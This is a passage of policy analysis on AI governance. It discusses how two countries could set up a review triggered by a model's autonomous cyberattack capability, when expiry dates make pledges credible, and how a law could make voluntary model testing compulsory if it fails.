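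An agreement between two countries cannot use majority voting, because each would have to consent to any change. The two governments could instead agree to meet for a review within 30 days if either found that a model could carry out a major cyberattack without human help. The review would then not depend on the political calendar, but a government that wanted to avoid the meeting could keep the test result to itself.

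Expiry dates seem less useful for pledges that are worth keeping even if the rival defects. Both governments would lose if a two-year hotline agreement lapsed, so neither could believably threaten to let it lapse unless the other negotiated something better. After the US-Soviet interim missile agreement expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it. An expiry date is more convincing on a concession that one side would be glad to withdraw, such as a delay in new chip restrictions.

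Governments have more power to enforce a next step at home. Kolcava recommends that public authorities set targets for voluntary programmes and back them with enforceable rules in case the programmes fail. The recommendation follows from the Swiss finding that exposing weak promises does little to raise demand for regulation, but the experiment did not test such a rule. An AI law could let developers test their models voluntarily until a fixed date, then make the tests compulsory unless outside auditors found that every leading developer had done them properly. Companies that wanted to avoid compulsory testing would have to make the voluntary promise work, and Congress would not have to rebuild support for regulation if the promise failed.
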